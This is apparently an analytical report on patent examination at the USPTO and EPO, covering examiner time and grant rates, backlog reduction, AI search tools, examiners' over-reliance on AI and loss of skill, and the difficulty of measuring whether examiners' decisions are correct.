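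The table shows the hours in one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex, and how much the grant rate rose above its GS-7 level. The last column separates the effect of promotion from the effect of years at the office.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise after allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
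| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| GS-13, may sign first office actions | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

As examiners' time per application falls by about half, their grant rate rises by 10 to 19 percentage points. The average grant rate over the period was 68 percent.

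Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same examiner at other grades, so the result isn't merely due to lenient people getting promoted. Promoted examiners are also unlikely to have received better applications, since supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group. As a check, the researchers looked at two things an examiner can't influence, the size of the applicant's company and whether the applicant had already filed in Europe and Japan. Neither changed much with promotion.

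Experience is a more serious rival explanation, because examiners might become more generous over the years. But grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell if the examiner stayed at the same grade. From their ninth year at GS-14, examiners' grant rates were over 5 percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections, and that each promotion cuts the time they have to build them.

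The study also found signs that examiners did less of the slow work. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of a patent's citations that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 5 percentage points, or by 2 after allowing for experience. This is a crude measure of search effort, and it covers only applications that became patents. Obviousness rejections fell by 5 percentage points as a share of all rejections. These take the longest to prepare because the examiner has to combine documents and justify the combination.

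A higher grant rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistaken grants, because junior examiners might reject too many applications. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the offices spend more on each application and apply similar standards. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to have succeeded at both foreign offices than those they granted at GS-7.

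The additional patents may be weaker than that average suggests. Suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 100 patents and 50 of them also succeed abroad. At GS-14 the examiner grants 128 from a similar pile of applications, and 43 percent of them, or 55, succeed abroad. So only 5 of the 28 additional patents succeed abroad. The 50 percent is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that grants rise as much for these applications as for others.

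A US patent can be valid even if its foreign counterpart fails, because foreign law differs a little and companies sometimes abandon foreign applications for business reasons. Neither of these has an obvious connection to when a US examiner was promoted.

Lighter supervision may also explain part of the result. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign some or all of their own work. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, when a senior colleague still had to approve everything, but supervisors may have informally relaxed their review as examiners advanced. Frakes and Wasserman reply that an examiner who was short of time would have a special reason to cut back on obviousness rejections, while one who was merely slacking would not.

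They estimated that giving every examiner as much time as one at GS-7 would lower the overall grant rate by about 14 points, which would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reported their estimate that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 points.

### What examiners do with more time

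The USPTO has also given examiners more time, first in 2010, when everyone got two more hours per application. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) studied secondary drug patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes a drug rather than its active ingredient. They judged validity partly by whether the EPO allowed the same invention. By their measures, the validity of these patents improved after the change. This supports the promotion study because every examiner got the extra hours, without any resulting change in rank or supervision.

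In 2019 the USPTO increased examination time again, by about 9 percent on average. Noncompliant office actions, those that violate at least one legal requirement, later fell by 27 percent, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal year 2023. GAO found that the office had not rigorously evaluated whether the extra time caused the decline, because it had never set a quality goal for the change.

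The figures fit the view that more time improves quality, but they are weak evidence for it. They are counts, so they would also fall if auditors reviewed fewer office actions. They start after the increase in time, so there is no earlier level to compare them with. Between 2020 and 2023 the office also changed its appraisals and introduced its AI search tools, and either could have contributed to the fall. Examiners still reported in 2023 that they didn't have enough time.

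### Who gets the two hours

Suppose a 20-hour examination includes 10 hours of search, and an AI tool cuts the search to 8 hours without making it worse. The examiner now needs 18 hours for the same work. If the office raises the output goal by a fraction *q*, the time available for each application falls to 20 / (1 + *q*) hours.

| Rise in output goal | Hours available | Compared with the 18 hours needed |
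|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 2.0 hours to spare |
| 5 percent | 19.0 | 1.0 hour to spare |
| 10 percent | 18.2 | 0.2 hours to spare |
| 15 percent | 17.4 | 0.6 hours short |
| 20 percent | 16.7 | 1.3 hours short |

A 10 percent rise uses up nearly all the time saved, leaving the examiner about ten minutes to look for the angling magazine. With a 15 percent rise, the examiner has to cut 36 minutes from other work. Reading the application and writing the office action are hard to shorten, so much of that time will probably come from judgement, such as deciding whether anyone would have combined the lure and the life jacket.

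If AI saves *s* hours of the *T* hours an examination used to take, the goal can rise by *s* / (*T* − *s*) before the examiner has too little time for the work. A saving of 2 hours out of 20 allows a rise of 2 / 18, or about 11 percent. If the examiner spends one of the two saved hours reading and checking the AI's results, the limit drops to 1 / 19, or about 5 percent. Examiners have told the USPTO that its AI tools make examination take longer, and any rise in the goal would leave an examiner in that position with too little time.

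Raising the goal by 10 percent cuts the hours per application by 9 percent, slightly less than a typical promotion does. In the 2017 study, each of the six promotions raised the grant rate by about 2 or 3 percentage points on average. If an office raised its goals by 10 percent because of a tool that saved no time, a reasonable guess is that its grant rate would rise by roughly the same amount as after a promotion.

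The saving will also vary between cases. A tool might save four hours on an ordinary lure and none on an invention with strange terminology. The average saving of two hours then helps only if the examiner can move time from the first case to the second, which is impossible if the office reclaims the four hours as soon as the lure is finished. The USPTO's system allows some of this movement because it checks output every two weeks and at the end of each quarter instead of case by case. A quota with a deadline leaves room for procrastination, but steadier incentives may lose some of the quality benefits of flexibility (Frakes and Wasserman, *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, 2024).

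### The campaign against the backlog

The USPTO has recently expanded AI search while raising output requirements. Its backlog of applications waiting for a first decision reached about 838,000 in January 2025. That September it announced it would reduce the backlog to under 599,000, a level it last had in 2020, but set no deadline. GAO's November 2026 audit, *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, describes three measures: requiring examiners to review more applications, reducing their training, and expanding the use of AI search tools.

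By August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000 applications, but the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11 percent since January 2025. Both can happen because the backlog counts only applications that no examiner has acted on. An application that gets a first rejection leaves the backlog but may still take a long time to finish the process. Work may be piling up at the later stages, since the count system favours first office actions and Law360 has reported a surge in requests for continued examination.

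The cleanup may also explain part of the longer wait. When an office decides applications that have sat in the queue for years, their long waits raise the average. The 11 percent figure therefore doesn't prove that a new applicant will wait longer.

Examiners are also leaving faster. In fiscal year 2020, 2.9 percent of them left. By fiscal year 2025 the attrition rate had climbed to 7.6 percent, and it was the same over the 12 months to August 2026. With about 9,000 examiners, that is an increase from roughly 260 to 680 departures a year. GAO calculated that unless attrition falls, the office is unlikely to reach its goal before 2031, even with examiners doing more work. If the backlog kept falling at its average pace since January 2025, the office would reach the goal in late 2029.

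It is less clear why examiners are leaving. MLex's *GAO says USPTO backlog reduction efforts threaten quality, examiner retention* (2026) summarised the audit as warning that heavier workloads may have caused more examiners to quit. The people GAO interviewed, including the examiners' union and former patent office officials, said the office's measures could contribute to high attrition. Their opinion is informed, but some examiners surely left for other reasons. Attrition had already reached 7.6 percent in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the month the office announced its goal.

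The effect on quality is even less certain. Examiners and others told GAO that the higher requirements and reduced training could lower the quality of examination. GAO reports this as a risk and does not measure any damage caused by AI. If quality did fall, it would be hard to tell how much AI contributed, because the office changed the workload, training and tools together. AI search might even be preventing some of the harm from the higher requirements and reduced training.

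### Whether a tool can replace time

Patent offices have good reason to use AI to work faster, because delay hurts both inventors and their competitors. While the lure application waits, its inventor can't enforce a patent, and a rival doesn't know whether it will be allowed to sell lit lures next year. Even a bad application can discourage competitors until the office rejects it. Graham reported that the acting commissioner hoped to cut reviews to one year with AI agents, which would remove much of this uncertainty.

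USPTO officials also disputed that more time would help much, telling GAO that it brings diminishing returns and that surveys show applicants are satisfied with timeliness and quality. The first point is plausible, since the twentieth hour of a search probably finds less than the second. But the promotion study suggests that more time would still make a difference, and applicants are poor judges of wrongly granted patents because they benefit from them.

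Some work gets faster without getting worse. A 2026 USPTO bulletin describes how the office sped up its processing of notices of allowance, which tell applicants that they will get a patent. The time per notice fell from 25 minutes to 6, and weekly output rose from 6,000–7,000 notices to about 15,000. The bulletin attributes this to automation and fewer manual steps and doesn't mention AI. Using the saved time to send more notices made sense because the office had already decided to grant these patents and only had to tell the applicants.

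In an April 2026 press release, the USPTO described its effort as reducing delays and the backlog "while improving quality". A month earlier, according to IPO's *USPTO Officials Highlight Backlog Reduction, AI Tools, and Anti-Fraud Efforts* (2026), Valencia Martin Wallace, then acting Commissioner for Patents, said the office was hiring aggressively and moving experienced examiners back to examination. New examiners would also start on real cases earlier in their training. More examiners would relieve the pressure, which a higher goal can't do. But new examiners need time from experienced colleagues, and starting with less training may leave them less able to notice a tool's mistakes.

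The examiners' union and the former officials told GAO that the current approach may not be sustainable. The EPO Staff Committee is concerned about AI steps that nobody reviews, and reviewing them would take time. An office that counts all the time AI saves as free for other work leaves out the time needed to check the AI. Staff representatives have an interest in lighter workloads, and managers in a smaller backlog. In 2025 the USPTO itself called the balance between quality, time and cost a "well-documented challenge", according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025).

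The drug patent study has some of the best evidence for each side. After a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary drug patents that the EPO also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. Frakes and Wasserman found no such effect for patents on active ingredients, which are easy to search for by chemical structure. The effect on secondary patents was also weaker when the US examiner might have had access to the EPO's search report on the same invention. Time pressure apparently does less harm when searching is easy or when someone competent has already done it.

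This suggests that a good enough AI search could replace some of an examiner's time. But the EPO's report comes from a trained examiner who has read the claims and judged which documents might invalidate them. An AI search that only lists documents with similar wording leaves that judgement to the reader. AI tools would have to produce something much closer to the EPO's report before an office could safely count on saving as much time.

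Frakes and Wasserman also estimated that if the USPTO spent 50 percent more time on one year's secondary drug applications, the savings on later lawsuits alone would exceed the cost. Cheaper generic versions of approved drugs would reach the market a combined 16.9 years earlier. The overall benefit is uncertain, because companies that expect shorter monopolies may develop fewer new drugs. But an office could make a similar calculation to decide what to do with saved hours, comparing the value of another hour on one application with the value of starting the next one sooner.

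The USPTO could test this by giving AI search to many groups of examiners and randomly assigning half of the groups higher output goals while the rest keep their old ones. Senior examiners who didn't know which group had handled a case would then repeat the search for a sample of decisions. If they found missed documents equally often in both halves, the higher goals would be justified. The office would also need to record all the hours examiners work, including unpaid ones, because they might meet the higher goals by overworking rather than by working more efficiently.

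A company that reviews AI-written code faces the same choice. Suppose an engineer checks eight changes in an eight-hour day, and an AI assistant cuts the time needed for an equally careful check from 60 minutes to 50. If the company raises the target to ten changes a day, the engineer has only 48 minutes for each and checks less carefully than before. The company will be tempted to do this because the AI that writes the code can produce more whenever the queue gets shorter.

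## Over-reliance and loss of skill among examiners

An examiner short of time can save some by trusting the AI. If the search tool returns ten documents about lit fishing lures and none shows the whole invention, the examiner may stop there and never look for the 2003 angling magazine that does. Over-reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong, can begin on the first day an examiner uses a tool. Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after working with automation, takes longer. It makes over-reliance more dangerous because examiners who have lost a skill are less likely to notice what the tool missed.

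### Two rates to measure

An office needs two figures to know whether its examiners rely on AI sensibly:

over-reliance rate = wrong AI outputs accepted / all wrong AI outputs

under-reliance rate = right AI outputs rejected / all right AI outputs

Suppose two examiners each review 100 objections drafted by AI, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Right objections accepted (of 80) | Wrong objections accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
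|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 76 | 4 | 20% | 5% |
| Examiner B | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% |

Both examiners accept 80 objections, so an office that counted only acceptances couldn't tell them apart, even though A makes 8 mistakes and B makes 32. B would make only 20 mistakes by accepting everything. An examiner who rejects some AI output may therefore still be checking it poorly.

In patent search, the worst AI errors are omissions of relevant documents. An examiner accepts an omission by ending the search without finding the missing document, and this usually leaves no trace. An examiner can also reject a correct output, for instance by skipping the decisive document on the AI's list.

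The USPTO and the EPO appear to have published neither rate. The USPTO's usage figures can't be used to calculate either, because they don't show which results examiners accepted. The EPO audits finished searches, and in 2025 its auditors found nothing affecting validity in 94 percent of the files they checked, up from 92.6 percent. That figure measures examiners and tools together, so it doesn't show how often the examiners corrected the tools. To calculate either rate, an office would have to identify which AI outputs were wrong, for example by having senior examiners judge a random sample without seeing what the first examiner decided.

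An experiment in radiology suggests that over-reliance can be severe. In a study published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. These figures don't measure over-reliance exactly, because a radiologist can reject the AI's rating and still choose another wrong one. Experience evidently helped, but wrong suggestions misled many of the experts too.

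The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias, or over-reliance, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Patent examiners might therefore do better or worse than other people who use automated tools. They have hours for each case and must give written reasons, which probably helps, but they also have to notice when relevant documents are missing from the screen.

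### What the examiner's own search adds

Suppose a decisive document exists for every application in a group. An examiner working alone finds it 60 percent of the time, and the AI's list contains it 70 percent of the time. If the two searches are independent, both miss it in 12 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.3). Together they find it in the other 88 percent, provided the examiner recognises the document when it is on the list.

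The table shows what happens if the examiner's own search weakens:

| Examiner's own search finds | Examiner and AI together find | Missed per 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 120 |
| 20% | 76% | 240 |
| Nothing, because the examiner stops searching | 70% | 300 |

In the second row, the examiner has lost two thirds of their search ability, and twice as many decisive documents go unfound as in the first row. Yet an office that compared its results with those from before it had AI would see the share of decisive documents found rise from 60 to 76 percent. It would probably call the tool a success, and the tool did help, but the comparison would not show the 12 points lost through the examiner's decline in skill.

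More generally, if the AI finds a share *a* of decisive documents and the examiner finds a share *h* of those the AI misses, together they find

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

This formula doesn't include the examiner's overall success rate. An examiner who still finds 60 percent of decisive documents adds nothing if all of them are already on the AI's list, and the pair then finds only the 70 percent that the AI finds alone. This could happen if the examiner reads the list first and then searches with its vocabulary and classification codes.

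A better tool doesn't necessarily make up for the examiner's loss of skill. If the share the tool finds, *a*, rises from 70 to 85 percent while the share the examiner finds, *h*, falls from 60 to 10 percent, the pair finds 86.5 percent, down from 88. The same arithmetic applies to an engineer who looks for bugs alongside an AI code checker, because the engineer adds value by finding bugs that the checker misses.

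### How examiners use other people's searches

Published studies don't seem to cover how examiners respond to AI lists, but several cover lists from applicants and from other patent offices.

In the USPTO's test of disclosure statements, 93 percent of examiners kept their decision after reading the references the applicant had listed. They may have searched well, read hastily or been reluctant to change their minds. Both groups did some work before they read the list, and GAO gives no result for the group that only searched beforehand. A third group that read the list at the start would have shown whether seeing it early changes what examiners look for.

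The applicant's list did change the first office action in the other 7 percent. At that rate, it would change the first office action for about 37,000 of the roughly 527,000 applications a year. This is only a rough estimate, because the participants were experienced senior examiners and the results were preliminary.

An older study, *Do applicant patent citations matter?* (Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat, 2013), followed more than a thousand cases through the patent office and found that examiners relied almost exclusively on prior art they had found themselves, rather than on references from applicants. Zura (2010), in *Study*, a blog post about an earlier draft, reports that applicants supplied over three quarters of the references but only 12.7 percent of those that examiners used to reject claims. A reference from an examiner was therefore roughly 20 times as likely to support a rejection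 as one from an applicant.

Much of that gap has an innocent explanation. Examiners mainly list documents they expect to use, and applicants write their claims to avoid the prior art they know about. Cotropia and colleagues considered the second point, but noted in the draft that examiners also ignored references that arrived after the applicant had written the claims. They concluded that examiners were probably disregarding applicants' lists. Anonymous commenters who said they were current or former examiners disagreed and said that most of what applicants send is irrelevant.

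Examiners seem to pay more attention to other patent offices. *When do the USPTO examiners cite as the EPO examiners?* (Wada, 2020) compared the documents that the US and European patent offices cited against the same inventions, in more than 40,000 groups of related applications. US examiners were more likely to cite the same documents as the EPO once the EPO had released its search report. This may be desirable, since a good search by one office can keep another from wrongly granting a patent. But Wada also raises the possibility of "shirking", in which the second examiner searches less because another examiner has already searched. The study can't show which happened, because it measures agreement rather than the quality of the search.

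In earlier work, Wada found that only about 20 percent of the citations US examiners used in rejections matched the EPO's, so the examiners don't copy the EPO wholesale. The low overlap is a healthy sign if each office finds good documents the other missed, as independent searchers would.

Two Japanese studies are encouraging. Japan began requiring applicants to disclose prior art in September 2002, and *Applicant Prior Art Disclosure and Examination Performance* (Kadowaki, Nagaoka and Maeda, 2025) used the change as a natural experiment. Between 2001 and 2003, the average number of documents examiners cited rose by 0.45 per application. Only 0.17 of that increase came from documents the applicant had also disclosed, so examiners were also citing more documents that applicants had not disclosed. Other changes could explain part of the increase, but the study's statistical analysis also concluded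 that disclosure added to examiners' searches instead of replacing them. Better disclosure also led to fewer later challenges to granted patents.

The closest parallel to an AI-generated list is an outsourced search. Yamauchi and Nagaoka (2015), in *Does the outsourcing of prior art search increase the efficiency*, studied this practice in Japan. Their initial concern was that examiners who don't do the search themselves may understand the case less well. According to a summary by Kadowaki and colleagues, outsourcing made examination faster and reduced appeals against both rejections and grants. Giving examiners a ready-made list therefore doesn't necessarily make their decisions worse, at least when a person prepared it.

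AI lists may produce more over-reliance than any of these. Examiners know that an applicant wants a patent, so they have a reason to distrust the applicant's list. That reason doesn't apply to the office's own tool, and the tool's results arrive when the examiner has the least information.

### The human in the loop at the EPO

The EPO addresses over-reliance by leaving final decisions to people. Its AI policy (EPO, 2025) also tells staff to independently verify AI output "wherever possible", but only "high-risk" systems have to allow effective human oversight. The policy's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and marking exams, but not patent search or drafting office actions. The policy lists job losses and the need for retraining as risks of AI, but does not mention that staff who keep their jobs may lose skills.

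PreSearch runs before the examiner's own search. Best (2026), in *Will the “Human in the Loop” please stand up?*, a report on an EPO conference, says that examiners often have a "pre-cooked" list of documents before they open the file. The term is Best's, not the EPO's. The order matters because an examiner who starts with the list has no independent search to compare it with.

Aledo Lopez replies that examiners decide which documents are relevant, and that the Active Search Division, in which three examiners work together on a case from the search stage, checks every search report before it leaves the office. The second and third examiners should catch many misreadings. But if all three start from the same list of documents, they may all miss what it omits, because judging the relevance of the listed documents doesn't reveal which others are missing.

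*AI and Quality*, a 2025 slide deck from the EPO Staff Committee, argues that staff have a strong incentive to reuse AI results without a critical review because speed still weighs heavily in their performance assessments. The slides also describe AI-autoclose, a classification procedure that the office introduced in June 2024 for fields where its model does well. If the model's classification symbols match those from another patent office or a non-specialist classifier, and certain other conditions hold, the software closes the file without sending it to an authorised expert. In the committee's poll of classification experts, 19 percent didn't know that this procedure existed, so they could hardly have been overseeing it.

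*EPO Examiners Point Out to the Heads of Delegations* (Schestowitz, 2025) reproduces a resolution on AI that EPO staff backed in June 2025 by 638 votes to 32, with 23 abstentions. In it, staff accept that AI can reduce routine work and improve quality, but they ask for training and dedicated time to master the tools. A year later, the EPO Central Staff Committee complained in *Which strategy is needed for the European Patent Organisation?* (2026) that the office had still not discussed whether it wanted AI to raise patent quality or simply to increase output. The committee also reported hearsay that the IT department was trying to automate the entire granting process with AI prompts.

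The staff representatives were in an open dispute with management, and their account of the incentives is an untested prediction about how examiners will behave. Management's assurance that examiners remain in control is also untested. Measuring the over-reliance rate, or how often examiners accept incorrect AI output, would help settle the disagreement.

### Evidence that people lose skills

Automation takes away some of the practice that examiners need to keep their skills. The EPO Staff Committee claims that classifiers stay proficient only if they review at least 700 files a year, though it gives no evidence for that number. An office with 100 classifiers who each review 700 files handles 70,000 files a year. If AI takes over 90 percent of them, as the EPO plans, the remaining 7,000 would give only ten people enough practice by the committee's standard. The office could assign those files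 to ten classifiers and keep them proficient, or divide them among all 100 and let everyone's skills decline.

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started to use AI to highlight possible growths. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards.

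The drop comes from comparing unaided colonoscopies before and after AI was introduced. *Brainrot* (2026) makes the study sound like a randomised trial by mentioning that colonoscopies were randomly assigned to use AI, but patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse.

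However, an earlier trial by Ladabaum and colleagues found that the same kind of AI didn't improve detection. The tool may have added nothing, or it may have found some adenomas that the doctors would have missed, while the doctors looked less carefully and missed others. The formula for joint search is consistent with both explanations.

AI can also help a great deal. In 2023 Lång and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 80,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With it, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas. The radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, and the AI group required 44 percent fewer readings. This is much stronger evidence than the colonoscopy study, but the trial compared groups of women,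 so it can't show whether the radiologists' unaided skill changed.

A trial of this kind could even hide a loss of skill. In a hypothetical example, doctors find a disease in 28 percent of patients before they have AI. After a year of using AI, they find the disease in 26 percent of patients when they have the tool and 22 percent when they don't. A trial at that point would show that AI adds 4 percentage points, although detection was higher before AI was introduced. A patent office that compared AI-assisted and unaided searches after years of compulsory AI use could miss a loss of skill in the same way. To detect the loss, it would need a measurement from before the tool arrived, which the USPTO doesn't seem to have.

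Aviation has the longest experience with automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises research by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots who use automation largely keep their manual flying skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) adds that some pilots failed to act unless the autopilot alerted them. If examiners are similar, they will still know how to write a Boolean query after years of AI search, but they may be slower to suspect that a search has gone wrong or to think of searching a less obvious field, such as life jackets.

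The evidence for loss of skill remains thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites one contested field study, findings from aviation, and some small or correlational studies in support, and a large body of research on earlier technologies as evidence against it.

### Examiners who have never worked without AI

The doctors in the colonoscopy study had learned their skill before they started using AI. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that later generations of doctors are at greater risk than the first to use it. Their risk is never learning the skill, rather than losing it, but the effect on patients is the same.

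The USPTO made Similarity Search compulsory in October 2025. Examiners who joined after that have learned the job while running an AI search on nearly every application, and the office has cut training over the same period. There appears to be no published comparison between these examiners and those who learned to search without AI.

New examiners at the EPO get 55 days of classroom training over two years and work under at least two experienced coaches, who can pass on habits that predate AI. In 2025 the office also added a module on advanced searching with its ANSERA software and required all staff to take a course on what AI can and can't do. But neither the EPO's account of its training nor GAO's account of examiner training in the United States describes a test of how well new examiners search on their own.

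The office could run such a test cheaply. It could give new examiners 20 old applications whose decisive documents it already knows, switch off the AI tools, and count how many of those documents they find. It could repeat the test after one and three years, and also give it to examiners with ten years' experience. If the new examiners kept improving, the office would have less reason to worry.

### Skills that can safely lapse

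Examiners once searched through drawers of paper patents, a skill they no longer need to practise. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* makes the same point about doctors, whose skills have always changed as medicine progressed. Whether losing a skill matters depends on how likely the AI is to fail, how long the failure would last, and how important the task is.

Patent offices can tolerate a visible failure fairly well. If the search tool goes down for a day, an examiner can work on something else, and an application that has waited many months can wait another day. A surgeon or a pilot can't postpone work in this way. Skills that examiners need only during an outage can therefore lapse without much harm.

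But when a search tool misses the angling magazine, it still appears to be working normally. To suspect the gap, the examiner has to understand the claim and know where people in the field publish. Domain expertise is also the main protection against applicants who choose their words to mislead the search. Losing these skills would harm an office more than losing any others.

The cost of losing them also depends on how good the tool is. If examiners who used to find 60 percent of the AI's misses stop looking, the share of decisive documents found falls by 0.6 × (1 − *a*):

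| AI's list contains the decisive document | Loss if examiners stop searching |
|---|---|
| 70% | 18 points |
| 90% | 6 points |
| 99% | 0.6 points |

At 99 percent, the examiner's search may no longer be worth the hours it takes, and the office should use those hours for something else. AI has improved so quickly that this could happen in some fields soon. Before letting examiners lose their skill at searching, an office would have to measure the figure in each field, on both plainly and evasively worded applications.

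New skills may also replace old ones. An examiner can learn which passages to emphasise in a similarity search, or how to question an AI assistant about a long specification. The EPO has built shared libraries of prompts for different technical fields. Even the EPO Staff Committee accepts that AI suggestions help classifiers discover neighbouring fields. An examiner who learned about a neighbouring field that way, such as life jacket lights, would be better at the job even when working without AI.

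### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) recommends withholding AI decisions until the end so that they don't influence people early on, but it doesn't test the idea. Buçinca and colleagues tested similar ideas in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants liked the most effective designs least. The task was about nutrition and took minutes, so the effect on a 20-hour patent examination could be quite different.

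The main drawback for a patent office is time, since examiners who do a full search first can't use the AI to shorten it. A quicker version would ask them to spend ten minutes writing down the features they consider most important and the fields they would search before seeing the AI's list. An examiner who had written "things that switch on in water" would notice if the list contained only fishing tackle. But if the examiners in the disclosure test kept their decisions partly because they were reluctant to revise them, people who decide first may also reject good AI output. An office that tried this remedy should track both reliance rates.

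Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners are paying attention. A patent office could similarly hide a decisive document from the AI's list, see whether the examiner finds it, and put it back before the examiner signs anything. If examiners found 60 of 100 hidden documents, the office could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 50 and 70 percent. That rate would still overstate how well examiners compensate for the tool's real misses, which are probably harder to find than documents hidden at random. Using documents that surfaced only when somebody challenged a patent would make the test harder.

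The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows that planted errors work well as a measurement. It is an open question whether they also make examiners more careful. They might, if examiners learn from them how often the tool fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. But examiners might resent the tests or learn to spot the planted cases.

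Periodic unaided work, the obvious remedy for deskilling, may not be enough. In the colonoscopy study, chance decided which colonoscopies used AI, so the doctors kept doing many without it. If their skill really declined, it declined despite regular unaided practice. One possible reason is that doctors usually don't find out when they miss an adenoma, and people learn little from practice without feedback.

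Patent examiners could get that feedback immediately. After an unaided search, the examiner would open the AI's list and see what each search had missed. If the USPTO did this for one application in 20 and it took two extra hours each time, it would add an average of six minutes per application. The office would get about 26,000 comparisons a year, more than enough to measure how much examiners add to the tool's results in each field. But each examiner would do only about three a year, which is too few to maintain a skill. Doing it for one application in five would give each examiner about a dozen, but it would add an average of 24 minutes per application, so the office would have to lower its output goals.

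## Measuring whether examiners' decisions are right

To measure whether AI causes its examiners to make mistakes, a patent office has to know which of their decisions were wrong, and it usually doesn't. If an examiner allows a patent on a lighted fishing lure that a 2003 angling magazine had already described, the grant will look correct until someone finds the magazine, which may never happen. If a competitor finds it in ten years, the office will learn of the mistake long after it has replaced the search tool that missed it.

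### Why the right answer is hard to get

Experts can disagree even when they have all the evidence. In 2025 the EPO asked panels of two patent attorneys and two of its own experts to assess 108 finished files. The panels on granted patents were split over how strictly to treat vague words such as "substantially" and whether detailed examples can support a broad claim.

A court may also hold a patent invalid under a legal standard that didn't exist when the examiner granted it. According to GAO, the USPTO therefore defines a quality patent as one that met the legal requirements and case law at the time of issue. This definition is fair to examiners, but it means a later court ruling doesn't directly measure their accuracy.

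Later verdicts also take years. A standard application at the EPO takes 36.5 months on average from filing to the decision to grant. Outsiders can then file an opposition, which asks the EPO to revoke or narrow the patent, and a standard opposition takes another 19.1 months. An office that introduces a search tool today may wait more than four and a half years for the first such verdict on an application filed today. Outsiders oppose only 2.1 percent of patents, so most never receive a verdict.

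Offices have five main ways to check decisions, each with its own bias:

| Method | Decisions it covers | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor review | A few per examiner, sometimes picked by hand | Flatters examiners if they or their supervisors influence what counts |
| Random audit | A random sample | Misses whatever the auditor also misses |
| Parallel examination | Applications that two examiners judge separately | Shared mistakes look like agreement |
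| Applicants' appeals | Rejections that somebody pays to fight | Reveals wrong rejections but not wrong grants |
| Oppositions and court cases | Patents that somebody pays to fight | Covers an unusual group of patents, years late |

### What courts and appeal boards can show

Court rulings are the most authoritative check on examiners' decisions, but they cover only litigated patents, which are not a random sample. GAO cites a 2015 study by Allison, Lemley and Schwartz in which courts held about 40 percent of litigated patents invalid. The USPTO argues that weak patents may reach court more often, because companies accused of infringement tend to license strong patents rather than challenge them. The bias could also run the other way if owners of hopeless patents avoid suing.

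The table shows two invented offices that each granted 1,000 patents:

| | Invalid patents | Invalid patents judged in court | Valid patents | Valid patents judged in court | Share of judged patents held invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 100 | 12 | 900 | 18 | 40% |
| Office B | 600 | 12 | 400 | 18 | 40% |

Office B makes six times as many wrong grants as the other office, but the two offices' court figures are identical. A 40 percent rate in court is compatible with almost any error rate in the office.

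Challenges before the USPTO's appeal board have the same problem. About a third of the patents in proceedings that ended in fiscal year 2023 lost some or all of their protection. One official told GAO that the calculation should include challenges the board turned away at the start, which would lower the figure.

These cases are more useful for showing how examiners go wrong. The USPTO studied them and found that, in most of them, the examiner had never seen the prior art that the challenger used. A likely reason was unfamiliarity with new technologies and their terminology. This suggests that the problem lies in the search, which AI is supposed to improve, although challengers may also prefer documents that the examiner hasn't already considered.

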